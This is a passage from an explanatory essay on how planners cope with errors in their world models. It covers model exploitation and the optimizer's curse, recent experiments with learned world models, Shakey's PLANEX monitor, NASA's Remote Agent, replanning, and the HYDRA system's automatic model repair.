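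The best planning horizon therefore depends on the quality of the model. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions, and estimated models of them from small samples. They judged every policy with a discount factor of 0.99, but planning with a smaller factor, which shortens the horizon, could produce better policies. The best horizon grew longer as they used more data. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, according to how much error accumulates around it.

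Jiang and colleagues explain their result as overfitting. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so if the rewards are known and there are no ties, the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities are. As the factor approaches 1, the number of policies that could be best, depending on those probabilities, grows to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible in a problem of this size. With more candidates, the planner is more likely to find one that looks best only because the sample was small.

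### How planners select errors

A planner chooses the plan its model rates highest, and a plan can get a high rating either because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. The chosen plan is therefore more likely to be overrated than one picked at random. Suppose the robot's map has one error, a door where there is really a wall. Most routes don't use that door, so a random route would probably be safe, but a search for the shortest route will use the door whenever it appears to offer a shortcut. This tendency to choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them is called model exploitation.

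Random errors in the model are enough to ruin a plan, because a planner that picks the highest-rated plan tends to pick one the model has overrated. Suppose it compares 100 plans, all really worth 0, and the model's rating of each contains an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each rating is correct on average, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5, so the planner typically chooses a plan rated about 2.5 and gets 0. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximate size of the overrating as σ√(2 log N) for N plans and errors with standard deviation σ. The formula is somewhat high for small N (it gives 3.0 for 100 plans), but it shows that the overrating keeps growing, though ever more slowly, as the planner compares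 more plans.

So far the curse produces only disappointment, because every plan was worth the same. It does damage when a better plan loses out. Add a familiar plan that the robot has carried out many times, which is worth 2 and which the model rates at exactly 2. The planner should choose it, but will choose a worthless plan whenever one of them gets a higher rating:

| Unfamiliar plans, all worth 0 | Highest rating among them, on average | Chance that the planner picks one of them | Average real value of its choice |
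|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

In this example, searching harder makes the result worse because it adds chances for a large error without adding good plans. A real search usually also finds some better plans, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Wider searches are riskier with learned models, which make larger errors in situations that were rare in their training data. The plans they overrate most therefore tend to involve those situations, and searching more widely finds more such plans.

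### Experiments with learned models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested for this effect in models that learn from recorded images. These models predict a compact numerical summary of the next image rather than every pixel. The planner rates a plan by how closely the predicted final summary matches the summary of a picture of the goal. A common test is PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into a given position.

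Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied the difference between a model's training data and the actions that a planner tries. The training data came from experts, but a planner that uses gradients can arrive at actions no expert would take. It works out how a small change in each action would alter the predicted result, adjusts the actions to improve that result and repeats this many times. When Agrawal and colleagues ran the plans for 50 maze problems in a simulator, the predicted distance from the goal shrank as the planner worked, but the real distance did not. They also tested a planner that used the cross-entropy method, which tries a batch of random action sequences, keeps the best few and draws the next batch from around them. With this planner, the predicted and real distances showed almost no such difference.

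One remedy is to run the planner's own plans in the simulator and retrain the model on what actually happens there. This raised success in the maze from 68 to 88 per cent, but left it at 76 per cent on PushT and 80 per cent on a task that involves getting past a wall. Agrawal and colleagues got better results by slightly altering the training examples, in whatever direction most increased the model's prediction error, and training on those. Success rose to 98 per cent in the maze, 92 on PushT and 96 on the wall task, which matched or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the time. They think the altered examples helped by making predictions change more smoothly with the actions, which removes false optima. More data on the planner's actions did not reliably have that effect.

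Jia and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method has this problem too. They examined whether planners fail because they search too little or because the model rates plans wrongly. They took short segments from recorded demonstrations and made the end of each segment the goal, so the recorded actions were a known solution. Whenever the planner failed, they used the model to rate the known solution too. If it was rated better than every plan the planner had tried, the search was at fault, because the planner would have chosen that solution if it had found it. Otherwise, the model's ratings were at fault.

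On PushT, where the planner rated 9,000 plans per task, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the ratings were at fault in all 67 failures with the first model. The rule for comparing an outcome with the goal was sound, since it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) when applied to the images that really resulted. It scored 0.54 on the model's predictions of those images.

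Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger. On PushT, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the first model and from 68 to 70 with the second. On Meta-World, the larger search found plans with better predicted results in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with the first model and rose from 27 to 34 with the second, though that gain could be chance. The correlation between improvements in predicted and actual results is a clearer sign of exploitation. It was 0.51 and 0.24 for the two models on PushT, but about zero for both on Meta-World.

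Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the planning effort at a single decision in 16 cases, using eight PushT scenes with each of two world models. A small neural network improved the plan in steps. After ten commands that were identical across runs, it got 4, 8 or 12 steps for the next decision and 8 for every later one. The planner succeeded in 9 cases with 4 steps, 8 cases with 8 steps and 7 cases with 12 steps, and extra steps never turned a failure into a success. With one model, four steps produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, which succeeded. Eight or twelve steps lowered the predicted cost to 10.3, but the robot failed.

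That is what we would expect from model exploitation, but both losses came from the same scene, so the experiment is weak evidence that more planning generally does harm. Chen also lists other possible causes, including later decisions and how the planner measures distance to the goal. In a separate comparison on 16 scenes, his network solved 8, while an existing planner using the same world model solved all 16 in about a tenth of the time, so the model was evidently good enough for the task when searched in a suitable way.

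A planner may expect more reward than it receives even if it isn't exploiting errors in its model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners on a simulated navigation task, and all of them overestimated their reward. The difference was a little over 2 when they planned ten steps ahead and about 2.5 at thirty. But the training method deliberately fitted the value estimates towards the high end, which would make any planner optimistic. A planner that combined gradients with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than one that used sampling alone.

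### Staying on familiar ground

One way to limit exploitation is to keep the planner close to situations covered by the model's training data. The *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* supports this with a second version of the simulation lemma. The bound in this version has one term for the model's error on the training data and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected it.

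Jia and colleagues tested two ways of using recorded demonstrations. In the first, the planner started its search from demonstrations similar to the current task. In the second, they averaged the 30 most similar demonstrations and carried out the result without using the model. On 168 new Meta-World tasks, where the model's ratings were poor, averaging solved 127 and starting the search from demonstrations solved 100 or 102, depending on the model. Using the model to pick the best of the 30 demonstrations solved at most 87.

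Averaging the demonstrations did worse than searching with the model when the model was good. On PushT, averaging solved 44 of 96 tasks, while a search that started from demonstrations solved about 80. On a task that required crossing a wall through its only door, averaging solved 3 of 64 and the search solved 59, because the demonstrations went through the door at different times and their average missed it. To check that the model's quality made the difference, Jia and colleagues reduced only the numerical precision of one model on PushT. On 96 new episodes, reducing it to four bits cut the search's successes from 86 to 6. Averaging solved 53 either way because it did not use the model.

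These methods need many demonstrations (300 per task on Meta-World). Averaging also required the target position of the robot's hand, and without it solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. Much of its advantage came from placing the hand correctly rather than from moving the object. A planner that stays close to demonstrations also can't find a much better way of doing the task than the one demonstrated.

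The other main remedy is to allow unfamiliar plans but lower their ratings. The planner maximises the predicted value minus λu, where u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about the plan and λ sets the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues mention this kind of pessimism as a standard precaution in systems that learn only from recorded data. In the example with 100 worthless plans, subtracting 1 from each unfamiliar plan's rating reduces the chance that the planner picks a worthless plan from 90 per cent to 13 per cent. But the penalty applies to good plans too. If one unfamiliar plan is really worth 3, it outranks the familiar plan 84 per cent of the time without the penalty and only half the time with it. A robot that avoids unfamiliar plans also collects no data about them, so its model of those plans stays poor even if the robot can update the model in use.

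The penalty works only if u is large where the model is wrong. Developers can estimate u by training several neural networks, called an ensemble, on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used an ensemble as the world model for training a policy. Ensembles can reveal where data was scarce, but they are unreliable at detecting changes that happened after the data was collected. Networks trained on records from before the barrier went up will all predict that the robot can go through D1, so u will be small.

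## How far do monitoring and replanning go if the model stays fixed?

Many failures don't require a change to the model. When a draught shuts door D1, the robot only needs to correct its record of the door and plan again. If the model correctly gives the robot a 95% chance of getting through D1, occasional failures are expected, and changing the model after each one would make it less accurate. The robot can handle both cases by replanning, which means making a new plan from the current state with the same model. Replanning relies on execution monitoring to detect when a prediction has failed.

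Engineers can also test a fixed model before a machine depends on it, while a robot that rewrites its own model in the field skips such checks. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control a spacecraft. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes how hard the program's developers found it to change a model safely. Even small changes needed laborious analysis, because parts of the model could rest on unstated assumptions that conflicted. The team sometimes left the model unchanged and banned the situations that would have required a change. A review board turned down 18 of 66 proposed changes to the software, including six of the last ten, because there was less and less time to retest the system.

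### Shakey's monitor

Shakey's execution monitor was a program called PLANEX. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how it chose each action. For every point in a plan, PLANEX worked out a *kernel*, the set of facts that must hold at that point for the rest of the plan to succeed. It worked backward from the end of the plan, where the kernel contains the facts the goal needs. The kernel before any step contains that step's preconditions, plus everything in the next kernel that the step does not make true.

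The errand of fetching a box from room 2 has five steps and therefore six kernels. Without the facts that never change, such as which rooms D1 connects, they are:

| Next step | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| 1. Go to D1 | D1 is open; the box is in room 2; the robot is in room 1 |
| 2. Go through D1 | D1 is open; the box is in room 2; the robot is in room 1, next to D1 |
| 3. Go to the box | D1 is open; the box is in room 2; the robot is in room 2 |
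| 4. Push the box to D1 | D1 is open; the box is in room 2; the robot is next to the box |
| 5. Push the box through D1 | D1 is open; the box is in room 2, next to D1; the robot is next to the box |
| None (finished) | The box is in room 1 |

Before every action, PLANEX searched such a list from the bottom up for the first row whose facts all held in the robot's current model, then carried out that row's step. Suppose somebody has already moved the box next to D1. Once the robot reaches the box, the row for step 5 holds, and PLANEX skips step 4. If the robot stops short of the box, the search goes up to the row for step 3, and PLANEX repeats that step. If the robot finds D1 shut before the box is through, no row holds, and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan.

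PLANEX checked the facts with a theorem prover, which took time, so Fikes arranged the kernels in a single table, which he and his colleagues later called a triangle table. It has a column and a row for each action, and a last row for the goal. Each cell lists the facts that the column's action makes true and the row's action needs. An extra column on the left lists the needed facts that were already true at the start. Each kernel is a rectangle of cells, and the rectangles overlap, so one false fact can rule out several kernels. "D1 is open" belongs to five of the six kernels above. If the box is not in room 1 and D1 is shut, those two checks are enough to show that the robot needs a new plan.

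Making a new plan took much longer. In tests by Fikes and colleagues, STRIPS needed between two and twelve minutes to find plans of four to seven steps when it could not reuse old ones. They said that making a new plan after every step would remove many problems of execution, but ruled it out as too slow. PLANEX instead had STRIPS find a way back to the old plan, with every kernel as a possible goal. Making any kernel true would let the robot carry on from there, and one or two extra steps were often enough.

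Fikes works through an example in which the robot has to push three boxes together, and its model contains three errors. The first box is already next to the second, an unrecorded box stands in the robot's path, and a door that the model lists as open is shut. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into the unrecorded one, backs off, photographs it and adds it to the model. No fact in the table has changed, so PLANEX repeats the step, and this time the robot steers around the obstacle. The first box isn't where the model places it, so the robot takes another picture and corrects the box's position in the model. PLANEX then skips the push meant to bring the first two boxes together. When the robot reaches the shut door, STRIPS plans a detour through a third room to fetch the last box. The robot then returns to the original plan for the final push.

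All three errors were in the robot's representation of the current state, and the programs that moved the robot could correct each one by touch or with the camera. The descriptions of the actions were right throughout. Fikes states explicitly that a true kernel guarantees success only if actions have the effects the model lists.

### Remote Agent

Remote Agent had to deal with broken equipment as well as wrong beliefs. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it for Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998 to test new technology. Operators usually send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as photographing certain asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and it worked out the commands itself.

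It had three main parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke the tasks down into commands and checked that they worked. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the commands and sensor readings with a model of each component's normal behaviour and known ways of failing. When something broke, Livingstone looked for a repair or workaround that would let the current plan continue. If it found none, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner.

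*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. The team had prepared simulated faults that looked real to the software. In the first, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. According to *Autonomy Practices* (Williams, 2012), a camera that stayed on violated the plan's power limits, so Remote Agent abandoned the plan. Its planner produced another in which the camera stayed on, and the spacecraft then took its navigation pictures and started the engine.

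The next morning, Remote Agent failed to send the command to stop the engine. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, a condition called deadlock. The spacecraft was in no danger. The engineers used the executive's low-level commands to gather information, then ended the run with about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives achieved.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, traces the deadlock to a timing error. In 1997 they had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive, using a model checker, a tool that examines every order in which events can happen. In the 1997 error, a program checked whether anything had changed and, if nothing had, went to sleep until a signal woke it. It missed any change that arrived after the check but before it fell asleep. The remedy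 is to prevent interruptions between the two steps. More than 300 hours of system testing on the ground had not triggered the error that occurred in flight.

The engineers wrote a patch within a day or so, but the mission's managers did not send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur and approved a new six-hour run with the unpatched software on 21 May. Remote Agent reset a device that had apparently failed. It also recognised a faulty sensor, which JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares to telling a bad engine from a bad warning light. When a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, it switched to others. The run completed the remaining objectives.

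A second real fault occurred during that run. A message about the state of the ion engine got lost before it reached Remote Agent, leaving it with a wrong estimate of that state. Bernard and colleagues write that this did no harm, that they already knew the software was vulnerable to lost messages, and that resending the readings at intervals could have prevented the problem.

Remote Agent handled every simulated fault, all of which its models covered. The two unplanned faults were in its own executive and in the software that passed messages to it, and Livingstone's models of the spacecraft described neither. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can diagnose and replan around failures its designers foresaw. It provides little evidence about other failures, and Bernard and colleagues concede that no method existed for characterising how the system would behave in novel situations.

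A diagnosis program can allow for faults that its model doesn't describe. Williams describes a method that gives each component an "unknown" mode alongside its normal and known faulty ones. The unknown mode places no constraints on the component's behavior, so it is consistent with any reading. If a valve behaves in a way that none of its other modes allows, the program can still identify the valve as the broken part. But a planner can't predict what that valve will do, so it can do little except use a different one.

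Replanning also has to finish in time. Late in the preparations for Deep Space 1, a compressed schedule left fewer gaps between tasks, and the planner sometimes failed to find a plan before its deadline. A fault might require a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days, and the team could not test them all. They picked 88, concentrated around the times when the structure of the plan would change, and estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times.

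### When replanning is enough, and when it comes too late

By 2004 computers were fast enough to replan whenever anything unexpected happened. That year, the first international competition for probabilistic planners tested programs on problems in which actions had several possible results. The winner, FF-Replan, largely ignored the probabilities. It first removed chance from the problem, for example by keeping only the most likely result of each action (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007, *FF-Replan*). It then passed this simpler problem to FF, a fast classical planner, and followed the plan until an action had an unexpected result. Then it called FF again from the new state.

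FF-Replan's success is the best evidence for keeping even a poor model fixed. It planned with a model that its designers knew to be wrong, yet it beat planners that accounted for chance. Yoon and colleagues found this surprising and offered FF-Replan as a baseline for others to beat.

Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux (2007) argued in *Probabilistic Planning vs Replanning* that the competition's problems had made replanning too easy, because bad luck usually did little more than cause delay. In their counterexample, you are stuck on a roof because your ladder has fallen. If you call out, someone will certainly put it back. If you climb down without it, there is a 40 per cent chance that you will fall and break your neck, after which replanning can't help. A planner that considers only the most likely result assumes that the climb will succeed, and chooses to climb because that takes one fewer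 step.

The same difference applies to doors. If a failed attempt at D1 leaves the robot in room 1, it can try again, and its chance of getting through within three attempts is 1 − 0.05³, or about 99.99 per cent. If a failed attempt instead sends the robot down a stairwell, it has only one try and a 5 per cent chance of destroying itself. A planner that ignores the probabilities treats the two cases alike. Replanning works when mistakes are reversible, and the planner can find out which ones are only if its model includes the bad outcomes.

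### Marking the gaps in a model

Designers often know where their model might be incomplete, even if they don't know what is missing. *Robust Planning with Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) lets them mark these places by listing an action's possible preconditions and effects alongside its definite ones. If the designer lists K possible preconditions and effects, there are 2ᴷ candidate models, one for each combination that could be real. A plan's *robustness* is the total probability of the candidates in which it reaches the goal.

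Suppose the robot only has to get from room 1 to room 2, and a second door, D2, also connects the two rooms. The designer thinks D1 might require a badge, and D2 might require a badge, the corridor lights to be on, or both. These three possible preconditions give eight candidate models. The robot has no badge, but the lights are on. A plan that uses only D1 works in the four models where D1 needs no badge, so if all eight are equally likely, its robustness is 0.5. A plan that tries D1 first, and then tries D2 if the robot is still in room 1, fails only in the two models where both doors need a badge. It works in the other six, so its robustness is 0.75.

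This calculation assumes that an action has no effect if its preconditions do not hold, which is one of two rules that Nguyen and colleagues consider. Under the other rule, one such action makes the whole plan fail, so trying D2 after D1 gains nothing. They also show that computing robustness exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. With 30 marks, there are more than a billion candidate models.

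*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) describes an earlier planner of this kind, DeFault. As it extends a plan, DeFault tracks the combinations of gaps that would make the plan fail, and it looks for plans with few of them. In Weber and Bryce's tests, it did best when it counted only the minimal combinations rather than every candidate model in which the plan would fail. PISA, which Nguyen and colleagues built later, was faster than DeFault and produced better plans in most of the domains they tried.

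Weber and Bryce also wrote an agent, Goalie, that acts on DeFault's plans and rules out candidate models as it goes. If the robot gets through D1 without a badge, D1 does not need one, and Goalie can rule out half of the eight models. If the robot fails, at least one of the possible preconditions that did not hold must be real. Goalie had fewer failures, replanned less and took fewer actions when it reasoned about the gaps than when it ignored them. But it learns only which of the designer's suspicions are correct, so if nobody thought of badges, none of the candidate models includes them.

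### Avoiding what went wrong

A robot can also work around an unsuspected error in its model by remembering where its predictions failed. Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020) introduced a method for this, CMAX, in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*. The robot takes an action and compares the result with the model's prediction. If they differ, CMAX leaves the model unchanged and heavily penalises that action in that state, so the planner looks for a route that avoids it. When there are too many states to visit one by one, CMAX also penalises the same action in similar states.

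The method was tested in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. In one task, the robot had to move an object whose weight was wrong in the model. In another, one of its arm joints did not work. The robot could complete such tasks without learning the object's true weight or why the joint would not move, because it could reach the goal in other ways.

CMAX is proven to get the robot to its goal if there is always a route that avoids every transition the model is known to get wrong. At the barrier, it would mark D1 as costly after one failure and send the robot through D2. If every door has a barrier, the guarantee no longer holds. CMAX can also keep avoiding a transition that would now work. If someone hands the robot a badge, the planner still treats D1 as costly because the model does not represent badges. In a follow-up paper on CMAX++, Vemula and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that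 CMAX does not find better solutions when a robot repeats a task, and added a way to learn the value of the transitions that the model gets wrong.

### Doing without a planner

Some researchers in the 1980s concluded that robots should not plan with a world model. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots from layers of simple behaviours that each linked sensors directly to motors. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander, and neither used a map. Brooks wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date. A robot that looks at D1 just before it moves cannot act on outdated information about whether the door is open, and it makes no long predictions in which errors could build up.

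Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers. Brooks points out in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would carry on as if it had found the can itself. PLANEX needed a table of kernels to take advantage of this kind of lucky event.

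Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, showed in *Pengi* (1987) that a program could play a video game this way. The player controls a penguin in a maze of ice blocks and kicks the blocks at bees that attack it. Pengi had no planner. It reacted to things it picked out by their current role, such as the bee chasing it, rather than keeping a record of every block and bee. Agre and Chapman admitted it played badly, but it could flee from bees and line up blocks to kick at them.

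Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that there are too many possible situations for a designer to decide in advance what to do in each. Twenty yes-or-no sensor readings allow more than a million combinations. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that a reactive system doesn't need a separate rule for each combination, because it can attend to the few objects that matter for the task.

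That answers the problem of size, but somebody still has to decide which objects matter, so reactive rules carry assumptions too. Herbert's grasping rule assumes that whatever comes between its fingers is worth picking up. A rule that drives a robot forward through any open doorway assumes that an open doorway lets robots through, so the robot will keep pushing at the barrier. A planner that makes this assumption at least states it in its preconditions, where an engineer can find and correct it. David Kirsh added in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that some tasks require a system to anticipate things it can't sense now, such as a future danger or what another agent will do. Fetching a badge from a distant office before going to the door is one such task.

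Later systems often combined both approaches. Remote Agent's executive reacted to events as they happened, while its planner looked days ahead.

### The door that needs a badge

PLANEX can handle a shut door because the robot can detect that the door is shut. At the barrier that lifts only for a badge, the robot drives toward the doorway and stops, still in room 1 and next to an open door. Every fact in the kernel for step 2 is true, so PLANEX repeats step 2. Fikes's published algorithm has no limit on repetitions, and it never calls for a new plan because the old one still passes its test.

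Replanning would not help, because even a planner such as FF-Replan would choose D1 again. The robot can try another door if it records the barrier as an ordinary obstacle or uses CMAX. Once every door has a barrier, neither method can find a route, even if a badge is lying on a desk in room 1.

The robot's experience contains evidence that the model is wrong. If attempts at D1 really succeeded 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, three failures in a row would happen about once in 8,000 tries, and ten in a row practically never. But a replanner uses only the current state, which does not include past failures. A monitor that counted them could at least make the robot stop and ask a person, as Waymo's taxis did at dark traffic lights. That works as long as somebody is free to answer. To get through the door by itself, the robot would have to change its model.

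## Can a planner find and repair the fault in its own model?

Langley divided the work of an agent in a changing world into acting, monitoring the results, diagnosing the cause of a surprise, and repairing the model. Shakey's software handled the first two. Remote Agent could also diagnose faults, but it looked for them in the spacecraft and treated its own model as correct.

Faults in a hand-written model are comparatively easy to find and repair because the model consists of separate statements. If gravity is one number in the model, a program can change that number and leave the rest alone. In a neural network trained by trial and error, no single part stands for gravity, so a change in gravity may require retraining much of the network.

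HYDRA, a system that covers all four parts, relies on this advantage. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, and DARPA's SAIL-ON programme partly funded the work. HYDRA's models are in PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can also describe continuous motion and events outside the agent's control. The team tested HYDRA in three simulated environments that other groups had created for studying novelty. In CartPole++, the agent pushes a cart in any of four directions to keep a pole upright on it for 200 steps. In Science Birds, a version of the video game Angry Birds, it launches birds at pigs sheltering in block structures. In PogoStick, based on Minecraft, it gathers materials and makes a pogo stick.

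### Comparing the prediction with the outcome

HYDRA works in episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. It makes a plan, carries it out and records the states it observes. It then simulates the same plan in its model and measures how far the predicted states are from the observed ones:

C(π, D, τ) = (1/|τ|) Σᵢ γⁱ ‖S(τ)[i] − S(π, D)[i]‖.

Here π is the plan, D the domain model, τ the observed trajectory and |τ| its length. S(τ)[i] is the observed state at step i, and S(π, D)[i] is the state the model predicts for that step. HYDRA measures the distance between the two states by treating each as a list of numbers, with true as 1 and false as 0. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight and is unrelated to rewards here. Small errors from sensors and rounding build up over a trajectory, and without the discount they could dominate the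 score.

If C exceeds a threshold, HYDRA looks for a repair. The designer has listed the numbers in the model that may change and a step size for each. Starting from the unchanged model, HYDRA adds or subtracts one step from each number in turn, simulates the plan again and recomputes the score. It then makes further changes to the most promising candidate, preferring candidates with low scores and few changes. The search stops when a candidate's score falls below the threshold.

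Suppose a robot's model has it moving 1 metre with each forward command. Somebody lays thick carpet in the corridor, the wheels slip, and the robot now moves 0.8 metres. After four commands, the model predicts positions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, but the robot observes 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. With γ = 0.9, the score is

(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.729 × 0.6 + 0.656 × 0.8) / 4 ≈ 0.37.

Let the threshold be 0.1, and let the designer's list contain the distance per command and the robot's starting position, both in steps of 0.1 metres. These are some of the candidates:

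| Change to the model | Predicted positions (metres) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | 0.37 |
| Distance + 0.1 | 1.1, 2.2, 3.3, 4.4 | 0.55 |
| Start − 0.1 | 0.9, 1.9, 2.9, 3.9 | 0.29 |
| Distance − 0.1 | 0.9, 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 | 0.18 |
| Distance − 0.1 and start − 0.1 | 0.8, 1.7, 2.6, 3.5 | 0.11 |
| Distance − 0.2 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 | 0 |

No single step is enough, so the search continues from the best one, which shortens the distance per command. A second step in the same direction gives a perfect fit, and the robot then plans with 0.8 metres per command.

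### Telling a lasting change from bad luck

The threshold has to be high enough that ordinary noise doesn't exceed it. Mohan and colleagues set it by hand for each environment, after looking at scores from episodes in which nothing had changed. For CartPole++, which their model describes accurately, they chose 0.009. Science Birds is much harder to model, so they replaced the general formula with one that adds 50 for every pig whose fate the model predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's predicted maximum height. They set the threshold for this score at 10.

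In Science Birds, HYDRA also waits to start a repair until a score has been too high for more than three episodes in a row. Like repeated failures at the barrier, several high scores in a row are unlikely to be bad luck. But waiting means the agent plays at least four episodes with a faulty model.

HYDRA has two other ways of noticing a change. The first is to look for unfamiliar objects. In Science Birds, a classifier sorts everything on the screen into 13 known types, and HYDRA flags a possible novelty if the classifier is less than 65 per cent confident. Mohan and colleagues report that this worked perfectly on six kinds of level with new objects, but that the classifier mistook another new object, an orange bird, for a familiar red one, although the agent could still play with it.

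The second monitor predicts the reward for each shot, using a neural network trained on about 15,000 examples from the unchanged game. A large error suggests that something is different. The table gives the results for this monitor alone as areas under the curve. Each value is the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a random example from the changed game than to one from the unchanged game, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

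| Change to Science Birds | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Gravity stops acting on birds | 0.91 |
| A butterfly gives nearby pigs extra health | 0.87 |
| A magician turns objects into pigs | 0.86 |
| A radioactive area kills any bird that enters | 0.76 |
| A blue bird splits into five | 0.55 |
| A new styrofoam block | 0.54 |
| A new orange bird | 0.54 |
| A new object teleports birds | 0.53 |
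| A storm pushes birds at certain times | 0.53 |

The monitor reacts to changes that affect how much a shot scores, so it is nearly useless for detecting new objects that have little effect on the score. The object classifier can detect some of those. The storm is harder to detect because it adds no object for the agent to recognise and may leave many shots unaffected.

### How quickly HYDRA recovered

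In the main CartPole++ experiment, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier after the seventh episode. They compared HYDRA with a planner that never changed its model and with two deep Q-networks, which are model-free learners that estimate values with a neural network. Only one of the Q-networks kept learning after the change.

All four had played almost perfectly before. The networks fell to about 20 per cent of the full reward. The planners fell only to about 40 per cent, because most of their model was still right. HYDRA recovered to nearly 100 per cent in as few as six episodes, while the network that kept learning needed 300 to reach about 40 per cent. One of HYDRA's repairs changed only the cart's mass in its model, from 1 to 10, so an engineer could read exactly what it had learned. The search for a repair took 19 seconds on average, or 1.34 seconds when HYDRA considered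 only repairs that change a single number.

This is strong evidence that repair can be fast, but the comparison favours HYDRA. Its designers had listed the cart's mass among the numbers that might change and set a step size of 1, so nine steps were enough to reach the correct value. The network was given no such information. Mohan and colleagues also say that they selected changes they expected the method to handle. The difference between six episodes and 300 therefore reflects rough advance knowledge of what might change, as well as the use of an explicit model.

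HYDRA did similarly well when the force of each push was doubled or quadrupled, which initially cut the reward by 80 to 90 per cent. In Science Birds, stronger gravity made the birds fall short, and recovery was slower and varied between trials. The agent returned to its earlier level of performance by the 28th of 30 episodes, but that level had not been perfect.

A change can also make a task easier. In PogoStick, Mohan and colleagues increased the number of logs the agent gets from a tree. HYDRA corrected its model after a single episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000 because it needed fewer actions. A monitor that checked only for failed plans would have missed this change.

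Not every recovery required a new model. In one altered Science Birds level, hitting the lower pig first brings down a tower of blocks that shields the other pig. HYDRA moves a failed task to the end of its list, so it eventually tried the pigs in the opposite order. It then won about half of its games, up from none, and still lost the rest because the other pig is difficult to hit. HYDRA kept the order that worked without learning anything about the tower.

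Increasing gravity in CartPole++ showed where repair stops helping. At 20 metres per second squared, about twice the normal value, HYDRA did well without changing its model. At 40 it did slightly worse and attempted a repair in 30 per cent of trials. At 80 it kept attempting repairs and never recovered. According to Mohan and colleagues, no push could control the pole at that setting, so even a perfect model would not have helped. It would have been more useful to recognise that the task had become impossible, but HYDRA has no test for that.

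### What HYDRA has to know beforehand

HYDRA's experiments assume that only one thing changes, that it changes between episodes, and that it stays changed. Mohan and colleagues defend the first assumption by analogy with broken machines, which rarely have two independent faults at once. If ten parts of the world each have a 1 per cent chance of changing independently in a given month, exactly one changes in about 9 per cent of months, and two or more in 0.4 per cent. But changes in a building are often not independent, since managers who install a barrier at D1 may install one at D2 on the same day.

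The list of repairable numbers is a more serious restriction. HYDRA can correct the weight of a cart or the strength of gravity because a designer listed them in advance. It cannot add a precondition or create a new fact, and Mohan and colleagues leave both to future work. At the barrier, HYDRA would detect that the robot is still in room 1 when the model puts it in room 2, then search through changes to numbers, none of which involves a badge. The published search algorithm stops only when it finds a repair that fits, so it would keep searching, much as PLANEX keeps driving at the doorway.

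Mohan and colleagues list eight kinds of novelty. They claim success at both detection and repair for two of them, new attributes of known objects and changes to global constraints such as gravity. They claim only detection for two others, new types of object and new interactions. Their environments did not allow tests of changes to the agent's goals or available actions.

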